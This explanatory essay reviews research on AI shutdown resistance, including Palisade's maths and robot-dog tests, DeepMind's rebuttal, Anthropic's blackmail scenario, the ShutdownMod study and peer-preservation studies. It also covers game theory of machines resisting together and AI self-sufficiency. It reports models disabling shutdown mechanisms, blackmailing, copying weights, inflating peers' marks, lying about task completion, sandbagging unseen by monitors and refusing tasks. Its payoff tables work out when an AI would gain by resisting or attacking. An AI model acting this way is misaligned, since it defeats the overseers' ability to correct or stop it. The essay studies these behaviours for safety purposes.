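A machine can have a reason to resist shutdown and never act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that whether staying on is useful to a system depends on its objective and constraints. An agent with a month-long task, for example, has much more unfinished work to protect than a model that answers one question. Even when staying on is useful, the machine will resist for that reason only if it recognises that someone may switch it off, works out that this would hurt its goal, and has no stronger reason to comply, such as a high value on obeying people. A model can also resist without this reasoning,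 for instance if training has rewarded it for finishing tasks whatever gets in the way. Researchers have therefore tested how models behave when someone tries to turn them off.

A machine that resists being shut down may still fail, because it needs some warning, enough time, and access to something that would help. Software can't hold a manual breaker closed, for example, however much a shutdown would interfere with its goal.

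A machine may protect its goal better by copying itself elsewhere than by defending the building that houses it. If the copy would pursue the same goal, the machine can let people cut the power. Copying the weights over a fast link may take less than a minute, so staff who suspect that an AI will resist should block its outgoing connections before they approach the breakers.

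## What tests of AI models show about resisting shutdown

Since 2025 researchers have been testing whether language models let people switch them off in the middle of a task. They look for *shutdown resistance*, meaning anything a model does to avoid or hinder being switched off. Some models resisted in most trials of one test, then almost stopped resisting when someone reworded a sentence in their instructions. Single figures from this work can therefore look frightening or reassuring, and explaining why models sometimes resist is much harder than quoting them.

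### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies whether people can keep AI under control. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to solve simple maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. A compliant model would make the request and leave the remaining problems unsolved. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

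The models differed widely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, picks out OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 as the three most capable. With no instruction to allow shutdown, they resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. That isn't very surprising, because their only instruction was to solve the problems. When the user's message also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction was given priority over "literally any other instruction".

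Schlatter and colleagues also found that an instruction to allow shutdown worked less well in the *system prompt*, where an application's developer sets standing rules, than in the user's messages. This was unexpected because OpenAI trains its models to give the developer's rules priority over the user's. Palisade said it didn't know why the instruction was less effective there.

The highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction was 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 98%. The interval is narrow because there were many trials. It covers chance variation between runs of this test, but not the much larger uncertainty about how the same model would behave in a different test. The figures from this test are also easy to misread. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Grok 4 resisted about 90% of the time despite a strongly worded instruction, while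 Thorstad reports 2%. If both are right, the position of the instruction may explain the difference.

In Palisade's first experiments, announced in May 2025, o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 trials when it wasn't instructed to allow it. With the instruction, only three models resisted, all from OpenAI. Palisade then tried clearer wordings, and reported in July that OpenAI's codex-mini still resisted in 47% of trials when told to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction. The 2026 study included newer models and found that models from other companies resisted too. The rise from 79% to 97% doesn't show that models became more likely to resist, because the two figures come from different conditions.

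### Survival, habit or confusion

People have offered three explanations for these results. One is that the models have a general *survival interest*. A survival interest is a reason for a system to keep itself running, as an end or as a means, and it doesn't imply feelings. A model with a general one would try to stay running no matter what task it had, perhaps because it learned in training that staying on is useful, or because it was imitating characters in stories.

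Another explanation is that models learn a habit of finishing tasks. Developers train reasoning models on a huge number of problems and reward correct solutions. Models may learn from this to get past anything that keeps them from finishing, including a shutdown warning. A model with this habit has a reason to stay on only until it hands in its work.

The last explanation is that the instructions were unclear. Someone who asks a model to solve ten problems, and also to allow a shutdown after the third, has given it conflicting orders, and the model may choose the wrong one to follow.

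In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to separate these explanations. They rebuilt the maths test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's. They counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, so a model that tried to hand in its answers early also failed.

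By this measure, Gemini complied in 7% of runs when given no instruction about shutdown and in 84% when told to allow it. In the runs where it didn't comply, its written reasoning was about finishing its main task, or at least not losing the work it had done. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told it that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and that it should keep asking for the next problem. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they added that a newer model would replace Gemini and that Gemini would be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also didn't resist in 500 runs under these instructions.

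In another test, the shutdown request came after the models had submitted their answers. All three complied every time, even with the original, less clear instructions.

A small replication found the same pattern. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, used Palisade's code to test o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It resisted in none of the 100 runs that used DeepMind's wording.

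Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs doesn't put the true rate at zero. If a model resisted in 0.3% of runs, the chance of seeing no case in 1,000 would be:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The DeepMind runs therefore rule out rates much above 0.3% with 95% confidence, and BlueDot's 100 runs rule out rates much above 3%. At a rate of 0.3%, an operator stopping 10,000 instances would expect about 30 to resist.

Palisade's researchers accepted much of this. They said they had never blamed a general survival motive, and agreed with Nanda that something like a drive to complete tasks was a large part of the cause. But they had found that some models still resisted when told that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions. They also said that people can always find some wording that eliminates a particular bad behaviour, so it matters how hard anyone had to search to produce it. Palisade says it saw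 resistance in roughly the second set-up it tried.

| Change to the test | Prediction if models have a general survival interest | Prediction if they have a habit of finishing tasks | Prediction if the instructions were unclear | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that shutdown comes before the task | They still resist | They resist less, but perhaps not never | They stop resisting | No resistance in DeepMind's runs, some in Palisade's |
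| Ask for shutdown after the task | They still resist | They comply | They comply | Full compliance |
| Say that the model will never run again | They resist more | No change | No change | More resistance in Palisade's runs, none in DeepMind's clearer version |

The middle row is the strongest evidence against a general survival interest, because a model that wanted to stay on for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. The best evidence for such an interest comes from Palisade, which found that every model it tested resisted substantially more when told it was the only copy and would never run again. Palisade thought this warning was unrealistic and that the models had probably worked out that the situation was fictional. The results would also fit a mild survival interest that a clear instruction can override, which Google DeepMind doesn't rule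 out.

Commenting on the results, Nanda distinguished between "narrow" and "general" instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because it can't finish its current task when off. In the general kind, training has led the model to try to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thinks the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following are enough to explain the maths test results. A critic replied that the narrow kind is what people have always worried about, and that current models give more weight to explicit instructions than to the reasoning that they must stay on to finish a task.

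The critic has a point when it comes to actually shutting an AI down. In Russell's thought experiment, the robot's only reason to stay on is to fetch the coffee, but it still disables its off switch. An emergency is also likely to come while an agent is in the middle of a task, which is when the tested models resisted shutdown. Clear instructions help a great deal, but someone has to write them in advance without knowing what the emergency will be.

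### Blackmail and a robot dog

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from various companies in a different way. In the best-known scenario, according to Thorstad, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* says that several models tried blackmail when they had no other way to achieve their assigned goal.

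The set-up was highly artificial. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that a harmful act was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so a model might have treated the scenario as a puzzle with one solution. Some models also reasoned about the company's interests rather than their own survival. The review rates the study as weak evidence for self-preservation. It gives the same rating to 2024 experiments by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in which a model reasoned explicitly about preserving its preferences and sometimes tried to copy its weights elsewhere, under conditions meant to provoke such behavior.

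Anthropic thought its artificial scenarios might underestimate, rather than exaggerate, how often models would do such things in reality. It found more self-preserving behaviour when a model treated the situation as real in its written reasoning. A scenario designed to leave no good options can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often the model would face such a choice at work.

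Palisade Research extended its shutdown test to a physical robot in 2026. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog that had to patrol a room. The model could see through the dog's camera and send it movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

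With 3 cases in only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, compared with about 42% to 62% for the simulation. The physical trials are therefore consistent with the simulated rate, but also with a much lower one. They do show that the behaviour isn't confined to text on a screen. But the button worked through software that the model could access. A button that disconnected the battery would have stopped the dog in all ten trials.

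### What newer models do

Most of the models in these studies are now old. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6. They cut off recordings of agents doing programming work, inserted a request to shut down, and looked at what the model did next. They ran 63,000 tests across the seven models, using 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six versions of the request and ten positions per recording.

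An agent that reads "stop now" in the middle of a job may be unable to tell whether the message comes from its operator or from an attacker, whom it shouldn't obey. Earlier tests had largely left this problem out. Biyani and colleagues let the models check whether the trusted operator had signed the request.

The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one collection, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks. That is about 1.9% overall. Every model failed at least occasionally, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never did so in more than 0.3% of tests on any collection. On Terminal-Bench 2 the researchers also tried genuine requests that models had no way to check, and fake ones planted in files that the agent read during its work:

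| Model | Didn't comply with a genuine request it could check | Didn't comply with a genuine request it couldn't check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
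| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that readily stops for its operator tends to stop for anyone if it can't check who is asking. Gemini obeyed most fake requests to stop, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all of them but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Signing the requests cut Fable 5's failures to zero and Kimi's by more than four-fifths. Much of what looks like shutdown resistance is therefore uncertainty about who is asking, which developers can fix fairly easily.

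Confusion about the instructions doesn't explain all of the failures. In the collection of real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, though these were less than 1% of all the tests there. In some cases the model agreed to stop but picked the wrong command. In others it put the task first. Kimi confirmed one request and then asked for a delay because its finished fix was "complete and unsubmitted". When told in another request that it had nearly used up its budget, Kimi took that as a reason to hurry. These cases fit a habit of finishing tasks better than confusion about the instructions.

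Models were most willing to stop when the request said the task had been cancelled. This fits a habit of finishing tasks, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. But an interest in surviving could also explain it, because that version of the request didn't mention terminating the model.

An operator who watched only for open defiance could easily miss the failures. In 77% of the responses that failed to comply in the runs without signatures, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

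In June 2026, Thorstad gave four reasons not to draw large conclusions from Palisade's study: it involved no serious harm, it was a single study of a single task, one model caused most of the trouble, and clearer instructions could reduce the resistance further. The newer study covers 150 tasks and sessions and finds some non-compliance in all seven models, so the evidence is no longer limited to one task or mostly to one model. But these tasks involved no serious harm either, and a model that fails to stop fixing a bug may still stop when carrying on would kill people. The best models' rates of non-compliance were also tiny.

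The tests may also understate how often models misbehave, if models behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Transcripts built on real developers' sessions scored 0.79 on average, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use, while those from the other two collections scored at least 0.94. Yet misbehaviour wasn't consistently more common in the realistic sessions, so these results give no strong sign that the models behaved well only because they had spotted a test.

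OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But Astra also has more control over its written reasoning, and when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing. Good test results are therefore somewhat weaker evidence about Astra than about earlier models. OpenAI also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

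Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". But by the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. These statements don't measure how often models resist shutdown, so they can't be compared with the figures in the table.

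Those incidents include the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which shows what agents can do when nobody has designed the situation to tempt them. METR's reviewers thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring system worked. As with the failures in the maths test, this looks more like trying too hard to succeed at a task than trying to survive. But the attack was far more harmful than anything in the shutdown tests, so the apparent lack of a survival motive isn't very reassuring.

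### How far this bears on a power cut

In all the shutdown tests, the switch was a message or a piece of software. A model could ignore the message, and in Palisade's tests it could interfere with the software. No tested model could have prevented a power cut by editing files, so the 97% figure is not an estimate of how often a power cut would fail.

The tests matter more for the software measures that people would try first, as OpenAI did in July. Operators should keep a software switch outside the model's reach and make sure it ends the program without asking the model to stop. If an operator has to ask, the newer results suggest signing the request and then checking that the work has stopped.

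The shutdown tests barely cover what a model might do before anyone tried to cut its power. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant in their study. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds that neither Anthropic's scenarios nor Greenblatt's experiments tested whether models conceal their abilities, gather resources or take preventive action over a long period.

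In most of these tests, the model was also warned about the shutdown. In Palisade's maths test the warning came one step ahead, and in Anthropic's scenario Claude had hours to respond. People cutting the power wouldn't have to warn the model, though secrecy would help less if the model was capable enough to expect a shutdown anyway. To find out whether current models are that capable, researchers would have to give an agent a long task and some influence over the people who could turn it off, then watch what it did before anyone mentioned doing so.

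## Whether AIs, robots and people share an interest in survival

In most of the shutdown tests, only one model faced shutdown. In a real emergency, people might have to switch off many AIs and robots at once, which would be harder if the machines helped one another. Although they all run on electricity, that doesn't necessarily mean they would be on the same side.

### Alike, interdependent or common

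The interests of two machines are *alike* if each has a reason to protect its own power supply. The machines are *interdependent* if each needs the other to do something for it. They have a *common* interest if each has a reason to keep the other running even when the other would be easy to replace, perhaps because both work towards the same goal.

Instrumental convergence gives machines only similar interests, not a shared one. A machine that calculates digits of pi has a reason to keep its own chips running, but not those of a machine that translates books.

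Similar interests can make machines rivals, even without hostility. Suppose two AIs share a 100-megawatt data centre and each could use 80 megawatts. If one uses 80, only 20 are left for the other. Cutting the grid supply would make this worse, because any backup diesel one AI used would be unavailable to the other later.

Robots and data-centre AIs are more likely to be interdependent. An AI in a data centre can't replace a failed pump without hands, and a robot with simple software can't plan the repair without an AI to direct it. They would hardly compete for electricity. If a working robot draws 500 watts on average, the supply of one 100-megawatt site could run:

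100,000,000 W ÷ 500 W = 200,000 robots

An AI would therefore give up very little computing to keep a few thousand robots charged, but it would have no reason to save any particular robot that it could replace. If the model that steers a robot runs in the data centre, as is the case for many robots, the robot is that AI's body and there is no second party for the AI to cooperate with.

### A game for two machines

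Two AIs that care nothing for each other might still resist a shutdown together if both stood to gain. Suppose people are about to switch off two AIs, A and B, and resistance succeeds only if both join in. If both resist, they finish their work, which is worth 10 to each. An AI that complies stops now but may resume later, which is worth 4. An AI that resists alone fails, and its owners delete it, which is worth 0. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

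| | B resists | B complies |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 10, 10 | 0, 4 |
| A complies | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria: both AIs resist, or both comply. If both resist, either would drop from 10 to 4 by switching to complying. If both comply, either would drop from 4 to 0 by switching to resisting. Both would do best by resisting together, but complying is safer because it guarantees a payoff of 4.

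Game theorists call this kind of game a *stag hunt*, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios based on standard games, uses it to represent the adoption of safe practices. People want the players to trust each other enough to cooperate in those scenarios, but not in the game described here.

If A thinks B will resist with probability *p*, resisting is worth 10*p* to A and complying is worth 4. A does better by resisting when:

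10*p* > 4, so *p* > 0.4

People can change that threshold:

| Situation | Joint resistance is worth | Complying is worth | A should resist if B's chance of resisting is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original game | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Joint resistance works half the time, and otherwise both AIs lose everything | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Joint resistance works 30% of the time | 3 | 4 | A should never resist |
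| The owners credibly promise to restart AIs that comply | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| The owners will delete both AIs even if they comply | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows that threatening an AI can backfire, because an AI that expects deletion whatever it does has nothing to lose by resisting. A manual breaker discourages resistance by making joint resistance less likely to work. A promise to keep a model's weights could also help if the model has a goal that a restart would serve and has reason to believe the promise.

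Numbers also matter. Suppose ten AIs face shutdown and resistance needs all of them. An AI that gives each of the other nine a 90% chance of joining in should still comply, because the chance that they all do is just below the 40% threshold:

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

If any two of the ten AIs could resist successfully, a larger group would make resistance easier. Communication helps the AIs in either case, because each can learn what the others plan. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through a message board, so operators have good reason to block such channels before they start switching agents off.

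### Copies and strangers

Copies of one model are more likely than unrelated models to make the same choice. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of resisting shutdown. Two unrelated models with that rate would both resist in 0.01% of cases. Two copies that always made the same choice would both resist in 1% of cases, a hundred times as often. Real copies fall in between, because they see different messages and choose their words partly at random.

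Similarity between copies can also help people, because if developers train a model to comply reliably, every copy inherits that training and has grounds to expect the others to comply. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy should also treat its own choice as if it determined the other copy's. If it should, the only possible outcomes in the game are that both resist, for a payoff of 10, or both comply, for a payoff of 4, so it should resist.

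Two instances with the same weights can have different goals. For example, one might be negotiating for a buyer and the other for the seller. Two copies working on the same project do have a common interest, but each has less reason to protect itself because the project can continue without it, as is also true of crash-proofed agents.

Some evidence suggests that models favour their own kind. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether five models acted as if they cared about the welfare of other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models in their own family than for others. Opus 4.8 also did more to help when helping required less sacrifice, and when the other model was larger or expressed more distress. Cassel and colleagues call this *apparent* regard because they can't easily tell what caused it. A preference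 in two of five models also doesn't show that all machines would be loyal to one another.

### Models that protect other models

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested more directly whether models would protect one another from shutdown, a behaviour they call *peer preservation*. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes their study of seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model worked for a fictional company, where it had to assess another AI or manage the files containing that AI's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown, and nobody asked the model to prevent this.

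All seven models sometimes protected the other AI. Some gave it better marks than it deserved, disabled the shutdown mechanism or saved its weights from deletion. Some cheated only when they thought nobody was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the peer, and Gemini 3 Pro saved a peer's weights in up to 97%. These are the most extreme results, so they don't show how often a typical model would do this.

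Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An operator can reassign a task that a model openly refuses, but may never notice when a model inflates a peer's mark.

Knowing of another AI also changed how some models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% when it didn't. Testing models one at a time may therefore miss some resistance that would appear in a group.

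A habit of finishing tasks explains much of the resistance in the maths tests, but it doesn't explain peer preservation well, because the models did their assigned jobs worse to protect another model. Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that schemes to avoid shutdown almost disappeared when prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Kahn that her prompts never stressed the goal's importance.

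Interdependence doesn't explain the models' behavior well either. They protected peers more when they had reason to trust them, but all seven gave some protection to peers that had been uncooperative. Song's team suggested that the models might be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data or applying their training against harm too broadly. They might also have a genuine motive to preserve others. Song said her team didn't know which explanation was right.

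*Peer preservation in LLMs* describes a later replication that makes loyalty to other AIs a less likely explanation. Four models had to assess either an AI facing shutdown or a human employee facing dismissal, and their willingness to cheat on the subject's behalf didn't differ significantly between the two cases. This fits the idea that models are too reluctant to harm anyone they work with. The result doesn't support the idea that machines take sides against people, but the behavior is still a problem for an operator who relies on one AI to report on another.

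The replication confirmed the general pattern in five models, including the greater protection for trusted peers, but the exact rates are uncertain. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points. When the Berkeley team reran that model with the same set-up, its results also changed. With about 50 runs per condition, a measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate from about 36% to 64%.

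Some of the models seemed to detect that they were breaking the rules. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification for going ahead. Another model sorted these transcripts, so the figure could contain errors. The replication also tested a small open model at three stages of its training. The combined rate of misbehaviour fell only from 16.3% to 15.1%, but the model went from mostly saving weights to more often pretending to comply. A developer who checked only for stolen weights would have greatly overestimated how well the training had worked.

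A second group, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, found that agents tried to hinder a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform, a Russian-language site citing the German newspaper Bild. One agent said that shutting down another system would be comparable to murder if it destroyed that system's context, memory or identity. If that reasoning drove the behaviour, saving a system's state before switching it off might make other AIs less likely to interfere.

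*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tested how models in charge of another model responded when it refused a task. All except Anthropic's models threatened the subordinate, and Grok and Gemini also lied by saying the task was complete. Gemini models had protected their peers in a different study. The contrast suggests that a model's role matters more than any general feeling for other AIs.

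### Why an AI might need people

For now, machines depend on people much more than on one another. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that "murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI because people run the power plants.

A rough calculation shows how far this protects people. Suppose an AI makes 100 units of progress a year towards its goal under human supervision, and each year there is a 5% chance that people will shut it down for good. It can expect to last 20 years on average, so its expected progress is:

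100 × 20 = 2,000 units

If it killed everyone and took over their computers, it might make 300 units a year. But if the power failed after six months, it would make only:

300 × 0.5 = 150 units

An AI that cared only about this goal would do much better by leaving people alive. That would change if machines could keep the power on for more than about 6.7 years, because 300 × 6.7 is roughly 2,000. The AI would need enough spare chips and fuel to last until its robots could build a chip factory, but it wouldn't need a working factory on the first day.

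This is why the protection ends once machines are *self-sufficient*, meaning they can power, repair and replace themselves without human labour. It could fail earlier if an AI wrongly believed it was self-sufficient, or had a goal it could complete within six months. People wouldn't need the protection from an AI that valued them for their own sake.

A 2025 RAND study examined what AI would need to cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate overheating of the planet. According to The Sociable, the AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain access to important physical systems, deceive or persuade people while avoiding detection, and survive and operate without human maintainers. Even an AI indifferent to its own survival would need to last long enough to reach isolated survivors, so an early power failure might save some people. Michael Vermeer, who led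 the study, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing extinction wouldn't be easy.

An AI could control people while still depending on them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, warns in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AIs might take over the world while still relying on people for important physical work. Such an AI would need power-station staff to keep working, but it wouldn't need to let them vote. Sienicki and Sienicki call a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe even if people survive and prosper.

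### How close machines are to doing without people

Cotra defines a *self-sufficient AI population* as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would include the chips, the power supply, and robots able to maintain and rebuild both. She thinks such a population might exist within five years, and that it more likely than not will within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, thinks there is a less than 10% chance that AIs will become self-sufficient within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Both agree that AIs are nowhere near self-sufficient today, and Lee accepts Cotra's guess that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AIs.

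Robots can already do some of their own upkeep. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH showed a humanoid robot, Walker S2, swapping its own flat battery for a charged one. This removes one reason to keep a person nearby, but the robot still depends on a working charger, a supply of new batteries and someone to repair its joints.

One of Lee's main doubts about robots is how often they need repair. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He also thinks robots' hands are far behind human ones, especially at tasks that need a sense of touch. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly.

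Cotra says factories are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, the total after ten years would be:

10,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10.2 million

That might be enough to replace many of the people AIs depend on. But if each robot lasted a year, only the last year's 5.1 million would still be working, and many of those would be repairing or replacing the others. Lee therefore watches robots' cost and durability as well as their numbers.

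Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company he visited has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he isn't sure why. Software can improve in months, but power stations, mines and factories take years to build, so recent progress in chatbots is only limited evidence that Cotra's date is right.

Machines would find it hard to keep their electricity on without people, because they would have to maintain power plants and lines as well as plug themselves in. Generating power on site shortens the lines, but the turbines still need maintenance. Lee expects people to remain necessary for awkward jobs spread over a wide area, such as climbing poles to replace cables. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile and still need a person there for the other 1%.

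Chips may be even harder. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. He reasons that workers at companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, know things about their machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AIs in this knowledge, since chip production is already struggling to meet demand. A sufficiently capable AI might also work it out from textbooks and experiments.

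An AI may also be able to do without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent AI directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, which would make the number of robot hands irrelevant. Production figures can't be used to predict when such machines would arrive, and Lee thinks they could take decades to develop.

An AI will probably need fewer people long before it needs none. Lee and Cotra can both imagine an AI directing human workers through cameras and earpieces, so that it needs their physical labor but not their expertise. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before AIs are fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. While an AI needs tens of millions of people, they can stop it by refusing to work. If it needed only a thousand, it might be able to bribe, threaten or persuade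 enough of them. Cotra wants researchers to map every human job in the AI supply chain and track how the number of jobs changes, which would give people some warning.

### Whether people and AIs could make peace last

If AIs' dependence on people is going to end, people could try to give AIs another reason to leave them alone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game between people and a highly capable AI that resembles the game between two machines. This game can have one equilibrium in which neither side attacks and another in which each attacks because it expects the other to.

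Suppose an AI that attacks people who trust it has a 60% chance of taking over, and that success would be worth 100 to it and failure nothing. Attacking is then worth 60 on average. The AI does better by attacking if living peacefully with people is worth 50, but better by leaving them alone if people raise the value of peace to 70.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest giving AIs legal rights through a form of legal personhood like a company's, which would help people and AIs make economic bargains. An AI that can make enforceable deals has something to lose from a war. It may also have a reason to want its trading partners to survive, at least while they have something to offer.

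However, a more capable AI would have a better chance of winning. If its chance of success rose from 60% to 80%, attacking would be worth 80, more than the 70 it would get from peace. Trade could even make this happen sooner, because an AI with money could lawfully buy chips, robots and power plants. Salib and Goldstein's approach is therefore most useful while AIs still need people, and less reliable afterwards.

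Trust would also be difficult to build. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that current AI development doesn't meet the conditions for cooperation. Even developers can't see what their AIs are aiming at. AIs have no reason to believe people are looking after their welfare, and no recourse if people break a bargain. Courts might help with broken bargains, but they can't reveal an AI's aims.

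Several prominent figures, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, oppose rights for AIs because such rights could make an off switch harder to justify. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that US law could allow both the rights and the switch. They consider future AIs that the law might recognise as *natural persons*, a status that people have from birth and that governments can't take away. A government can dissolve a company whenever it chooses, so an AI with only a company's status would have much less protection. Alexander and Simon don't think today's language models qualify as natural persons, and they don't argue for building systems that would.

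Alexander and Simon's answer depends on whether an AI is deleted or suspended with its weights and current state saved. They compare suspension to quarantine or pretrial detention, which the law permits for public safety even though people have a right to liberty. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They also argue that giving AIs rights might make shutdown easier in practice, because filing legal papers to shut down a cooperative AI is safer than fighting one that expects to be destroyed.

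That last argument assumes an AI would respond to the offer, and nobody has shown that a highly capable one would. The legal process could also take too long. In the earlier example of an agent that needs 48 hours to copy itself, waiting a day for a judge made the shutdown 13 hours late. A workable law would have to let people suspend an AI before the hearing.

Some people think keeping the weights isn't enough. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that retiring them could damage the relationship between AIs and developers. She says newer models mind much less, but worries that they have adapted in an unhealthy way. Models learned to talk about death from people, so it is hard to know how much weight to give what they say about retirement. A model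 that minds retirement less also seems easier to switch off.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) that people may one day build AIs without knowing whether they are persons. Refusing these AIs rights could mean mistreating persons on a huge scale. But granting them full rights could mean treating deletion as murder, and perhaps some safety tests as violations, to protect machines that feel nothing.

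Suspension limits the harm from a mistake in either direction. If the AI was a person, it has lost time and may get compensation. If it wasn't, people have paid to store a file they didn't need. They would still have to guard that file, and a dangerous AI might have to stay off for good.
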